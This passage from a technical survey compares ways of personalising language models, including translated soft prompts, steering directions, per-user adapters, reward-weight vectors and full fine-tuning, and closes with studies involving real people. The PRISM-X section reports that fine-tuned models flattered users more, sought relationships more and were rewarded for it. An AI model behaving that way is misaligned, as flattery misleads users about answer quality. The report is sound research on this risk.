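A soft prompt works only with the model it was fitted to. Another model may use embeddings of a different length, and even at the same length, the same values represent something different. Replacing the shared language model would therefore make every user's soft prompt useless. LoRe's user weights don't have this problem, because they apply to a separate reward model that can stay in place when the language model changes.

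PUMA, introduced in *Don't Start Over* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), translates soft prompts from the old model to the new one. A network $\Phi$ maps a user's old prompt $p_u$ to a new prompt $\Phi(p_u)$. Training adjusts $\Phi$ so that the new model, given $\Phi(p_u)$, predicts users' past behavior. The new model and the old prompts stay frozen.

PUMA trains the network $\Phi$ on only a sample of users. It groups users by the similarity of their old prompts, then samples from each group, mostly choosing people whose ratings vary moderately, along with some whose ratings vary little and some whose ratings vary a lot. After training, $\Phi$ can translate everyone else's prompt without their past data.

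Zhao and colleagues tested an upgrade from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 3-billion-parameter one. The task was to predict the star ratings that 30,287 Amazon customers gave to films and television programmes. Each customer had one soft token. The error in the table is the root mean square error, in stars.

| Soft prompts for the new model | Error | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.235 | – |
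| Retrained from scratch | 0.941 | 24 hours |
| PUMA, trained on 2,000 users | 0.932 | 0.5 hours |
| PUMA, trained on all users | 0.914 | – |

Translating prompts with PUMA was 50 times faster than retraining them for the new model, and slightly more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learning a single mapping for everyone generalises better than fitting thousands of prompts separately. The mapping network also has 88 million trained weights, so it can learn about the rating task itself. A fairer comparison would retrain the prompts together with a shared network of the same size.

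Errors did not build up over repeated moves. As the prompts moved through a chain of five models from different developers, the error went from 0.935 near the start to 0.928 at the end. Combining a user's prompts from two old models reduced the error from 0.929 with the better one alone to 0.922. The other tests used Yelp ratings and clicks on news stories. It is still unknown whether a preference for, say, blunt answers would survive such a move.

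### UPSHIFT: a steering direction from a user's feedback

People often correct a chatbot by asking it to shorten an answer, show the derivation or leave out the table, without labelling a preference pair. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) turns such requests into a steering direction without training, so it has no population stage.

Take one conversation, or session, $s$. The user asks a question, the model responds, the user gives feedback and the model responds again. At a chosen layer, UPSHIFT averages the hidden states (the activations passed from layer to layer) over the tokens of each response. Call the result $h_{s,0}$ for the initial response and $h_{s,1}$ for a revised one. The direction for user $u$ is the average change over $S$ sessions:

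$$v_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(h_{s,1}-h_{s,0}\big).$$

When the user asks something new, the system adds $\alpha v_u$ to the hidden state at that layer as the model writes each token. A developer uses validation data to choose the layer and the strength $\alpha$.

The calculation assumes that each revision is better than the version before it. UPSHIFT adds up differences between preferred and rejected responses, as Drift does to fit its user vector, but it uses hidden states instead of attribute scores.

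Averaging the changes across sessions is supposed to keep the user's preference and cancel unrelated changes. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state tracks brevity and another tracks how much code a response contains. If the changes in three sessions are $(1,2)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, their average is $(1,0)$. The brevity change remains because the user wanted shorter answers every time, while the changes in code cancel out. If a programmer always asks for more code, the code changes would not cancel, but the extra code may then be part of the preference.

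Wang and colleagues created 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles. A language model played each user in 60 four-round conversations with a Qwen3 model. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then judged responses on ten new topics as that user would. The best version used the last response in each conversation instead of the first revision. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the average Elo rating from 1,364 to 1,605. A lead of 241 Elo points corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the lead was 250 points.

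Much of this gain doesn't seem to be specific to the user. For five users, the researchers also tried other people's directions. The user's own direction was better in every setting, but only by 32–72 points with the smaller model and 37–105 with the larger one. A lead of 72 points means winning about 60% of comparisons. The ratings come from different sets of comparisons, so the gaps can only be compared roughly, but they suggest that another person's direction would have produced well over half of the 241 points.

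That could happen because averaging removes what varies between sessions but keeps whatever later responses have in common for every user. Later responses may, for instance, be more specific because the conversation has supplied more context. The simulated users may also have wanted many of the same things, since a language model had to infer their tastes from professional biographies. Subtracting the average direction of all users from each user's direction would isolate the personal part, but it would require a small extra stage to compute that average across users.

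The sign and strength of the direction both matter. With the smaller model, adding the best direction beat subtracting it by about 240 Elo points. On PrefEval, a benchmark where a user mentions a preference long before the question it applies to, steering raised the share of suitable responses from 68.8% to 76.4% at $\alpha=0.05$, but increasing $\alpha$ to 0.07 brought no further gain.

UPSHIFT needs access to the model's hidden states, and each direction is specific to one version of one model. After an upgrade, a developer would have to recompute the directions, though the old conversations might be enough for that.

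### How topic gets into the direction

A person's past texts have a topic as well as a style, and a steering direction computed from them can pick up both. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, call the unwanted topic information semantic residue. If a gardener's old messages all mention plants, their average hidden state represents plants along with the gardener's tone. Adding that average to the model's hidden states could make the model mention plants in a letter to the bank.

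Subtraction removes whatever the two texts have in common. UPSHIFT compares two responses in the same conversation, so most of the topic cancels. The difference still contains everything the feedback changed, and some feedback is about content. For example, a user who asks for the costs of a kitchen renovation wants costs included in that answer, not in every future answer. Only averaging over many varied conversations can remove the effect of such requests.

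FleetPilot (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Fleet Pilot*) makes the comparison stricter by keeping the response identical, so its wording can't cause a difference in activations. It runs an old request and its recorded response through the frozen model twice, once with related items from the user's own history in the prompt and once with items from other people's histories. The direction is the difference in activations between the two runs, averaged over the tokens of the response.

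For the histories in the prompt, FleetPilot selects the user's own items by their similarity to the request, but samples other people's items without regard to similarity. The difference between the runs therefore reflects both the user and the topic. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the topic, length and factual content of the histories may all affect the direction. Selecting other people's items by the same similarity measure would give a cleaner contrast.

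Topic information in a steering direction does less harm in FleetPilot than it would in a system that uses one direction for every request. FleetPilot stores two directions for each past interaction, one from the activations after the attention step and one from the output of the feed-forward network that follows. For a new request, it retrieves the most similar past interactions, averages each of the two kinds of direction separately, and adds each average at the point in the model it came from. A gardener's plant-related directions would therefore mostly be used for questions about plants.

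FleetPilot also puts part of the user's history into the prompt, so the relevant baseline is the same kind of prompt without steering. Steering gave modest gains over the best of several prompt lengths. For 200 users, it raised the ROUGE-L score (times 100) from 15.2 to 16.7 on news headlines and from 21.5 to 23.1 on paper abstracts. Accuracy in choosing the right web function for a user rose from 84.2% to 85.7%.

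GLASS, a method by Chen and colleagues, tries to separate style from topic with a sparse autoencoder. This network encodes a hidden state $h$ as a long list of features $z$, most of them zero, and reconstructs the hidden state as $\hat h = W_d z + b_d$. Individual features tend to be easier to interpret than the entries of $h$. GLASS averages the features over all $N$ tokens the user has written, converts the average $\bar z$ back into a direction, and uses that direction as a prior for the user's overall style.

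This step can't remove topic by itself. The reconstruction is linear, so

$$W_d\,\bar z + b_d = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(W_d z_j + b_d\big) = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat h_j.$$

The direction is the average of the reconstructed hidden states. If the autoencoder were perfect, this would equal the average of the original hidden states, including the plants, so any separation must come from what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Keeping only the features that stay active when the user changes topic would use the sparse representation more directly.

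GLASS adds a second direction for the type of writing requested. It groups the user's past requests, for example into emails and forum posts, and within each group contrasts the user's text with text the model generates when given other people's examples. Both texts answer the same request, but they may differ in content as well as style.

The table gives results for news headlines. The judge is GPT-5, which rated how personal the text was from 1 to 5.

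| Method | ROUGE-L × 100 | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 13.1 | 1.12 |
| Average hidden state | 13.6 | 1.77 |
| StyleVector | 15.2 | 1.95 |
| GLASS | 16.4 | 2.09 |

StyleVector is an earlier method that contrasts a user's text with a neutral version written by a model. Without its second direction, GLASS still scored 15.5 on ROUGE-L, well above the plain average of hidden states. The algebra suggests that this gap comes from reconstruction errors or from a better choice of layer and strength. When Chen and colleagues changed the topics and lengths of the texts in users' histories, directions from the autoencoder lost less accuracy than others. This is evidence that the autoencoder's directions contain less information about topic, whatever the mechanism. Even so, GPT-5 rated GLASS barely 2 out of 5.

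PerFit restricts the steering direction instead of cleaning it. According to the LatentPersonal paper by Chen and colleagues, PerFit looks for a low-rank space that contains the shifts between users' hidden states, and personalises the model by intervening there. Each user then needs only a few coordinates, which should make them less likely to capture incidental details of that user's history. Some of those coordinates could still encode topics that vary widely between users. *PersonaFactor* (2026) offers some support for the low-rank assumption. In Qwen3-8B, a user's history and a separate set of preference factors shifted the hidden state along partly shared directions, and using both shifted it further than either did alone.

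GLASS is designed to make the model write like the user, and FleetPilot's headline and abstract tests also give higher scores to output that resembles the user's own text. Matching a user's style is a different goal from giving them the answers they prefer. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who writes a terse prompt doesn't necessarily want a terse answer. Of the steering methods here, only UPSHIFT takes its direction from what users asked the model to change.

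## Comparison with full fine-tuning, per-user adapters and separate reward models

A user vector can be short because most of what the system has learned is in parameters that all users share. The alternatives give each user many more parameters, in a full copy of the language model, a private adapter or a separate reward model. Whether the extra parameters help depends on how much data each user provides and what the system has to learn from it.

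Some of the studies below measure whether real or simulated people prefer the system's answers, while others measure how well a system reproduces what a person has written, rated or tagged.

### Storage and serving cost

If a model has 8 billion parameters and a hidden size of 4,096, and stores each number in 2 bytes, a full copy for one user takes 16 GB.

A rank-8 adapter for a matrix with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns has $8(d_1+d_2)$ numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with a query matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a value matrix of 1,024 by 4,096. An adapter on both matrices in every layer has

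$$32\times 8\times\big[(4096+4096)+(1024+4096)\big] = 3{,}407{,}872$$

numbers and takes about 7 MB. Ten soft tokens have 40,960 numbers and take 82 kB, while a vector of ten weights takes 20 bytes. For a million users, full copies would take 16 million GB, adapters about 6,800 GB, soft tokens 82 GB and weight vectors 20 MB.

Size also affects serving. A graphics card with 80 GB of memory has room for about four full copies, or for one shared model and thousands of adapters. If a user's copy or adapter isn't on the card, the server has to load it first. At 50 GB per second, this takes a third of a second for a full copy and about 0.1 milliseconds for an adapter. The server also can't batch requests for different full copies together, because each copy has its own weights.

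A weight vector takes almost no storage, but it only scores text, so the system has to generate several responses to choose from or steer each token. A fully fine-tuned copy of the model or an adapter changes what the model writes, so the system needs to generate only one response.

### Separate reward models

PReF provides the most direct test of separate reward models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reward model for each simulated user on that user's answers alone. Each model needed over 500 comparisons to reach full accuracy, about 25 times as many as PReF needed.

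The separate model has to learn from one person's choices both which qualities distinguish the responses and which of those qualities the person likes. PReF has already learned the qualities from other users, so it only has to fit this person's weights on them. Even with the rest of the network frozen, the separate model's output layer has 896 weights, compared with eight in PReF's user vector.

With 5 to 40 answers, freezing everything except this layer worked best, because training the whole network on so few examples caused extreme overfitting. With 100 or more answers, training the whole network at a very low learning rate worked better.

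PReF learned its base rewards from other simulated users' labels, so it doesn't reduce the total amount of data by a factor of 25. A service with only a few users would have little data to share among them. For the 8-billion-parameter model above, a personal output layer on a frozen network would take only 8 kB, so storage isn't the main obstacle to separate reward models.

Experiments by Thonet and colleagues show that training fewer weights doesn't by itself improve accuracy on new questions. On the fantasy-character questions, they trained some of the separate reward models through LoRA adapters instead of changing all the weights. With Phi-4-Mini as the backbone, this reduced accuracy on the training questions to 73.4%, so the adapters memorised much less. But accuracy on new questions also fell, from 63.9% to 60.2%, even further behind FaST with its 20 weights.

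FaST's advantage depends on how well the small language model scores those features. When both methods used Llama 3.2 3B as the backbone, FaST led fully fine-tuned reward models by only 1.3 points on the fantasy characters and 0.1 points on general questions, though it used 20 weights per user rather than a whole network.

### Training all the weights on one user's feedback

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train the language model itself on a user's ordinary follow-up messages. Their method, SDPO, uses the fact that a model can often improve an answer after seeing the user's reaction.

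Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the model's response and $o$ the user's next message. SDPO runs the same model on $y$ again, this time with $o$ in the prompt, and compares the two probabilities of every token:

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the original probability of the $i$-th token, given the tokens before it, and $q_i$ is its probability when the user's next message is included in the prompt. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose an email draft opens with "Hey", which had a probability of 20%, and the user then asks for a formal tone. If including this message lowers the probability to 2%, then $A_i = \ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and training makes the model less likely to open later emails with "Hey". When the user's next message is unrelated to the response, the values of $A_i$ stay close to zero.

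In the main personalisation test, a simulated user wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. The trained 4-billion-parameter model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. The researchers updated the model after every 16 interactions, so it had received only about three updates by the 50th. When they reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour.

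An 8-billion-parameter model also learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones. The preferences came from profiles such as disliking emojis or filler praise.

These results show that full fine-tuning doesn't always need thousands of examples. But the preferences were simple, and the simulated user was told to comment only on them. Fifty such comments give much more information about a user than fifty choices between two responses. The original model also did about as well as the trained model when the profile was written into its prompt, so a sentence of text could have replaced an 8 GB copy of the model.

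The judge, another language model, was told to consider style and ignore factual correctness, so the test can't show whether the personal copies became less accurate. In a separate experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 real conversations, and general benchmark scores mostly held steady or rose. That result is reassuring about the method, but the training used pooled data from many users. *PRISM-X* compares pooled training with personal training using real people.

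Full-weight updates also raise a safety problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could gradually train the model toward unsafe behaviour, because SDPO doesn't distinguish harmless from hostile feedback. A service that keeps a separate copy for each user would have to check every copy repeatedly.

### OPPU: one adapter per user

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives each user a private adapter. Its method, OPPU ("One PEFT Per User"), has become the standard baseline for adapter methods. OPPU first trains a shared LoRA adapter on other users' data to teach the model the task, then merges that adapter into the weights. It then freezes the merged weights and trains a new adapter on one user's history. If the history contains only the user's own texts, the adapter learns to continue them.

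The tests use LaMP, a benchmark built from user records such as product ratings, film tags, paper titles and tweets. The researchers chose the 100 users with the longest histories for each task. The average history ranged from 56 items for film tags to 960 for product ratings.

OPPU worked best at predicting a user's judgements. It raised accuracy on film tags from 47.8% to 60.0% and lowered the average error on product ratings from 0.223 to 0.179. Putting one relevant past item into the prompt, without a private adapter, gave an accuracy of 58.7% and an error of 0.214.

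The adapter added less on writing tasks. For paper titles, it raised the ROUGE-L score (times 100) from 41.5 to 44.2, while one retrieved title without the adapter gave 44.5. For tweets, it raised the score from 47.4 to 48.3, while one retrieved tweet without the adapter gave 52.1. Combining the adapter with the retrieved item beat either alone, scoring 45.7 for titles and 53.3 for tweets.

Private adapters have a clearer advantage when nothing in the user's history resembles the new request. Tan and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the 100 least relevant items in each user's history. On the task of identifying which paper a researcher cited, the accuracy of retrieval then fell to 62.6%, below the unpersonalised model's 65.9%, while the adapter's accuracy stayed at 68.3%.

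### How much of an adapter is personal?

Storing a separate adapter for every user is wasteful if the adapters are largely alike. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) tested how alike they are, using adapters trained with OPPU. For each adapted matrix, it identified the 32 output directions that best described other users' adapters. These directions make up 0.8% of the output space but captured 54–68% of the squared size of a new user's changes, compared with 0.8% for randomly chosen directions.

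Sui and colleagues' method, LINEUP, replaces private adapters with a shared bank of 32 small adapters, each of rank 4. It uses the user's history to choose candidate adapters, then mixes four of them according to the current request. They made the mixture depend on the request because the usefulness of a shared direction varied widely between requests from the same user.

LINEUP then adds a user vector $c_u$ of eight numbers, which adjusts the hidden state $h$ at several layers:

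$$h' = h + V_\ell\, c_u.$$

All users share the matrix $V_\ell$, which differs between layers, so the eight numbers select a steering direction at each layer. A shared network computes a starting value for $c_u$ from the user's history. The user stage then refines $c_u$ and leaves everything else frozen.

The comparison covered six LaMP tasks with Llama 2 7B and eight baselines: the unmodified model, a model adapted only to the task, retrieval, OPPU, PerFit and three methods that reuse or generate adapters. LINEUP had the best average on all 12 measures. It reached 64.5% on film tags, compared with 63.2% for PerFit, 61.9% for OPPU and 55.2% for retrieval. On tweets it scored 55.1 on ROUGE-L, against 52.2 for OPPU. Some differences were small, such as its 0.4-point lead over PerFit on news categories, which is less than the variation between LINEUP's runs.

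The storage difference is much larger. OPPU's adapters had 4.19 million numbers per user, while LINEUP's vector takes 16 bytes. For 1,024 users, Sui and colleagues calculate 8.60 GB for OPPU and 151 MB for LINEUP, nearly all of which is shared across users. LINEUP needs less storage than OPPU with 17 or more users.

But most of LINEUP's personalisation comes from reading the user's history, as in the encoder methods, and not from the eight numbers. Without them, the shared bank reached 63.4% on film tags, already above OPPU. Adding the starting value raised accuracy to 63.9%, and fitting that value to the user raised it to 64.5%. The 16 bytes exclude whatever the service must keep from the history, although the 32 bank scores computed from it would take only another 64 bytes.

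LINEUP helped less when the history was very short. With a single past item, it reached 80.6% on news categories, compared with 79.3% for OPPU and 78.3% for the model without personalisation. With the full history, LINEUP reached 82.2%.

### Generating an adapter on a phone

Training a private adapter takes far more memory than running the model, because it requires computing gradients. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that high-end phones have 12–16 GB of memory for everything they run. The weights of one model designed for phones take 3.2 GB even when compressed to 4 bits each.

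Their solution is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The phone's language model, with a small extra adapter, turns examples of the user's writing into an embedding. A set of small two-layer networks then converts this embedding into the matrices of a personal adapter. Each of these networks has a narrow middle layer whose few values act as weights on learned adapter parts, much like the user vector in LatentPersonal.

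The population stage trains the hypernetwork on many users, away from the phone, and also trains it to match a model that has the user's examples in its prompt. Creating an adapter on the phone takes only forward passes. Afterwards the phone can delete the extra parts of the hypernetwork and keep the adapter, so later requests don't need the examples in the prompt.

Augenstein and colleagues tested Gemma models with 1 and 2 billion parameters on writing Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and paper titles in the style of users they hadn't trained on. They compared the hypernetwork with one common adapter for everyone, a common adapter trained to use examples in the prompt, and a private adapter for each user. The hypernetwork had the best or nearly the best average ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap, in every setting. In almost all settings for reviews and posts, it scored higher than the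 common adapter for more than three quarters of users. Paper titles were difficult for every method.

However, the ranking depends on the measure. The model with examples in its prompt was best at predicting the tokens users wrote, but had the worst ROUGE-1 scores. Neither measure shows whether users would like the texts.

Augenstein and colleagues expect the hypernetwork to serve unusual users poorly, because it relies on similarities to people in the population stage. They think that only training on such a user's own data would significantly improve the results. That would favor private adapters in a way that average scores can't capture, but they didn't test it.

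### Aplaud: small corrections for few answers

Surveys are closer to the usual preference setting, because each person gives only a few answers and these express opinions. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 to 40 of a person's earlier answers to predict how they will answer new survey questions.

They first train one shared LoRA adapter on everyone's answers and use a singular value decomposition to write it as $U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are directions that the adapter detects in its input, those of $U$ are directions that it adds to the output, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ sets their strengths. For user $u$, the weight matrix becomes

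$$W_u = W_0 + a_u b_u^\top + s\,U S_u V^\top, \qquad S_u = \Sigma + C_u.$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix and $s$ is a constant. The small matrix $C_u$ changes how strongly the shared directions act and how they combine. The vectors $a_u$ and $b_u$ add one change outside the shared directions. A more compact version, Aplaud+, replaces $C_u$ with the product of two thinner matrices.

The tests cover four Pew surveys and the General Social Survey, all answered by real Americans. On average across the surveys, Aplaud+ correctly predicted 60.7% of answers with Llama 2 7B and 61.7% with Mistral 7B. OPPU predicted 58.0% and 60.4%, and an ordinary shared adapter predicted 55.2% and 56.7%. GPT-5 predicted 51.5% when its prompt contained a profile of the person and 59.7% when it contained that person's five most relevant past answers.

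So with few answers, small corrections did slightly better than private adapters. The choice of shared adapter mattered too. AdaLoRA, a variant without personalisation, averaged 59.7% with Mistral, only two points below Aplaud+. On the General Social Survey, AdaLoRA predicted 56.5% of answers correctly, compared with 46.1% for Aplaud+. A developer who starts from a weak shared adapter could mistake a general improvement for personalisation.

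Aplaud's corrections are small only compared with large adapters. OPPU's adapters in this study had rank 64 and covered seven matrices per layer, which comes to 5.2 million numbers per layer and about 336 MB per user. Aplaud's corrections take up 2.1% of that, or about 7 MB, as much as the rank-8 adapter calculated earlier. The vectors $a_u$ and $b_u$ account for three quarters of this size. Without them, accuracy with Llama 2 averaged 58.0%, the same as OPPU's. Training takes one or two minutes per user on a data-centre graphics card.

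### Privacy

Who sees a user's data depends more on where fitting and generation happen than on how many values are stored. Tan and colleagues argue that users could own their private adapters and plug them into a shared model without giving their history to a provider. This requires access to the model's weights and a machine that can do the training. The most accurate versions of their method also put past items or a written profile into the prompt, so the provider still receives this information if it runs the model.

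A short vector is easier to keep private. Thonet and colleagues fitted their 20 weights on an ordinary CPU, so a user's own computer could do the fitting. A service could then send several responses with their feature scores, and the user's device could use the vector to choose one. The vector would never leave the device, though the service would still see the user's questions.

Even a small user vector is a privacy risk if the service holds it, because a single weight could reveal a political or religious preference. Sui and colleagues say that histories and user vectors both still need access controls.

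Deleting someone's vector doesn't remove their influence on shared parts, such as the base rewards or a hypernetwork, because those parts contain information from the people in the population stage. Augenstein and colleagues propose training the hypernetwork inside protected server hardware. They leave differential privacy, which would limit what anyone can infer about a participant, to future work.

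### When extra capacity pays

The storage figures in the table are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although some of the tests used smaller ones. The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the options.

| Option | Data per user in tests | Storage per user | Work for one response | Accuracy | To keep fitting data on the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
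| Full copy | 50–200 messages | 16 GB | One response from a separate model | 85–95% wins over the original model, simulated user | Large graphics card |
| Private adapter | 56–960 past items | 7–336 MB | One response | Good on ratings and tags, close to or below retrieval on writing | Graphics card |
| Generated adapter | Examples that fit in one input | As for a private adapter | One response | As good as private adapters on writing, or better | Phone, for small models |
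| Correction to a shared adapter | 20–40 answers | 6–7 MB | One response | 1–3 points above private adapters on surveys | Graphics card |
| Separate reward model | 50 to over 500 choices | 8 kB to 16 GB | Several responses and scores | Matched PReF only after 500 pairs | Graphics card |
| Ten soft tokens | About 2,300 pairs | 82 kB | One response with ten extra tokens | 91% on the length test, seen users | Graphics card |
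| Ten weights | 5–50 pairs | 20 bytes | Several responses and scores | Matched a 500-pair reward model after about 20 pairs | CPU |

Extra capacity is most useful when a user has a long history. OPPU's gains came from users with dozens to hundreds of past items, and in PReF's baseline, training the whole reward model was worthwhile only with about 100 answers or more. With fewer preference labels, a short vector of weights on good base rewards is the better choice if those rewards measure what the user cares about.

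Imitating someone's writing also takes more than ten weights, because it means reproducing their vocabulary and phrasing. But it doesn't always require a private adapter. In the 2026 studies, shared factors and generated adapters did at least as well as private adapters, and a retrieved example often came close.

A short vector can't hold new knowledge, such as the names of a user's colleagues or the terms used in their field. An adapter can hold some of it, but a prompt may be a better place for it. When Tan and colleagues had a model identify which paper a researcher had cited, a private adapter raised accuracy from 65.9% to 68.3%, while a written profile raised it to 75.6%. Using both raised it to 77.2%.

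Updating the language model's weights can still help when each user has few labels, because learning what a user likes is a different problem from learning to write it. Thonet and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model separately for each simulated user, using DPO on 50 or 64 answers. A language-model judge preferred the fine-tuned models' responses to the original model's 75% of the time. Best-of-N sampling from a frozen model, using FaST's reward to choose the response, won 64% of the time. Some of the advantage of fine-tuning may come from imitating the chosen responses, which GPT-4o had written.

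Their best versions did slightly better, at 77–78%, by combining a small reward with a large trained model. They fitted 20 weights to the user's answers, then used the resulting reward to rank newly generated responses and fine-tuned the model on them. The reward can rank any number of responses without asking the user again, so the user's answers only have to determine 20 weights. This requires a separate training run and set of model weights for each user.

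## Results with real people and with simulated users

In most of the experiments so far, language models judged the responses, often while also simulating the user. The largest test with real people is *PRISM-X*. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back after nearly two years to talk to models trained on their earlier ratings. The 530 who returned were born in 52 countries.

### Four models side by side

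Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which. The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it. The pooled model was the same Llama after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. The personalised model was trained with P-DPO on those ratings and received the participant's own ten soft tokens as input. The prompted model was an unmodified Llama, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, given a description of the participant. Some descriptions gave only demographics, such as age and employment. Others added a profile GPT-4o wrote from the participant's survey answers, conversations and ratings.

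Participants completed four rounds in random order. Three covered the same kinds of topic as PRISM, and one, on emotional wellbeing, was new. In each round, participants wrote an opening prompt, saw one answer from each of the four models and picked the best. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated the conversations, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, though they did not actually pay.

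| Model | First choice (%) | Rating out of 100, relative to generic | Weekly price, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0 | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training alone produced three quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings. When participants' first choice was one of the two fine-tuned models, they chose the personalised one 53% of the time. That difference was just short of statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the two models ranked about equally after the conversation. Only the finer rating scales showed a clear difference, with the personalised model 1.46 points ahead. Results were similar in all four rounds, including the one on emotional wellbeing.

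Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalised. Different people ask about different things, so a model can learn from pooled data which kind of answer suits which kind of question. If participants returned to their old topics, the pooled model would have suited them even without information about who they were.

Changing preferences seem a less likely reason for the small gap. The share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32% between the two studies, but 92% agreed that the instructions they wrote for an AI system in 2023 still reflected their preferences.

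Participants also said which opening answer felt most personalised, and the four models ranked in the same order. The pooled model had no information about the participant, yet it felt more personalised than the prompted model, which had a description of them. In 79% of trials, the answer that felt most personalised was also the participant's favourite. A user's feeling that an answer is personalised is therefore poor evidence that personalisation has worked.

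### Length, flattery and friendliness

The fine-tuned models' opening answers averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the first choice by 1.57. At that rate, compared with the generic model, length alone would multiply the odds by about 1.25 for the fine-tuned models and 0.82 for the prompted model. The actual figures were 1.46 for the personalised model, 1.31 for the pooled model and 0.80 for the prompted model. Length could therefore account for most of the pooled model's lead and nearly all of the prompted model's deficit.

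After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model still had a significant lead over the generic one on all three main measures, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. They conclude that individual personalisation has benefits beyond longer text. That is plausible, but the lead over the generic model also includes any effect that training on the PRISM ratings has for all users. The adjustment could also remove real personalisation if the user vector made answers longer for people who wanted longer answers.

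GPT-5.4 scored the models' responses from 1 to 10 on four traits. The table compares the two fine-tuned models with the other two. The last column shows how participants' ratings changed with each extra point on a trait, with length and the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Effect on rating per point |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.50 or slightly less (0.46) | +4.9 |
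| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | None |

Sycophancy here means flattery and excessive agreement. Relationship-seeking means acting as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of each trait's contribution: 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. Participants seem to have rewarded specificity most, but sycophancy and relationship-seeking together contributed nearly as much. These figures combine the personalised and pooled models, so they don't show whether a user vector makes sycophancy worse.

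### Which kinds of personalisation people accept

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising a model on how useful they were, how comfortable participants were with them, and how much control participants felt they had. Methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the system averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences without asking averaged 53. Participants found stated preferences and ratings of answers the most acceptable sources, and found physiological responses and psychological characteristics the least acceptable. They saw chat history as useful but felt that using it gave them less control.

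A user vector fitted to preference pairs uses the kind of feedback that people found most acceptable, but one computed from someone's listening history, such as Spotify's soft token, uses information that they never gave for this purpose.

### What PRISM-X leaves open

All 530 participants were seen users, whose vectors were trained together with the language model's weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a vector fitted later, with those weights frozen, would work for a new user, or whether a vector would help a model that had never been fine-tuned on the population.

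No participant talked to a model that used another participant's vector, so some of the 1.46-point lead could come from the different training loss or the extra parameters rather than from personalization. But a better vector might have produced a larger lead. PRISM has little data per person and only short answers, so a small gain doesn't prove that people's preferences are nearly the same.

### PReF with 28 volunteers

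Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a background in science or engineering. They used base rewards learned from simulated users and fitted a new vector of weights for each volunteer. The volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF's question-selection method chose the first 15 pairs, which the researchers used to fit the vector. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a personalised revision of it. The volunteers didn't know that the task had two parts.

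The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. That interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, which fits the large differences between volunteers. Some preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of style attributes, such as humour and formality, may not have included anything that mattered to the nearly indifferent volunteers.

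This is encouraging evidence that a few answers can be enough to adapt to a new user while the shared weights stay frozen. But the study had no pooled baseline, and a reward for the average volunteer might also have selected revisions from the same pool that most people preferred to the original. To isolate the effect of the user vector, volunteers would have had to compare the revision selected for them with one selected for somebody else.

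### Predictions from Arena votes

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, make that comparison with predicted choices. They analysed about 115,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. They model a user's reward as a weighted sum of 13 style features, three attributes of the language model and a score for factual accuracy, plus other terms that are the same for everyone. The style weights depend partly on the prompt.

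Most Arena votes can't be linked to other votes by the same person, so the researchers estimated how widely the weights vary in the population rather than any real person's weights. The estimated differences are large. A response with a table beats an otherwise identical one 54% of the time for a user with average tastes, but 42% of users prefer the version without the table. Only 9% of users prefer shorter responses.

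The researchers then drew simulated users from this distribution. Ten language models answered 4,916 prompts, and a program called a router chose which answer to give each user. The table shows how often the user would prefer the chosen answer to the usual one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user.

| Choice | Predicted wins (%) |
|---|---|
| Best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54 |
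| Best of ten Gemini answers for the average user | 56 |
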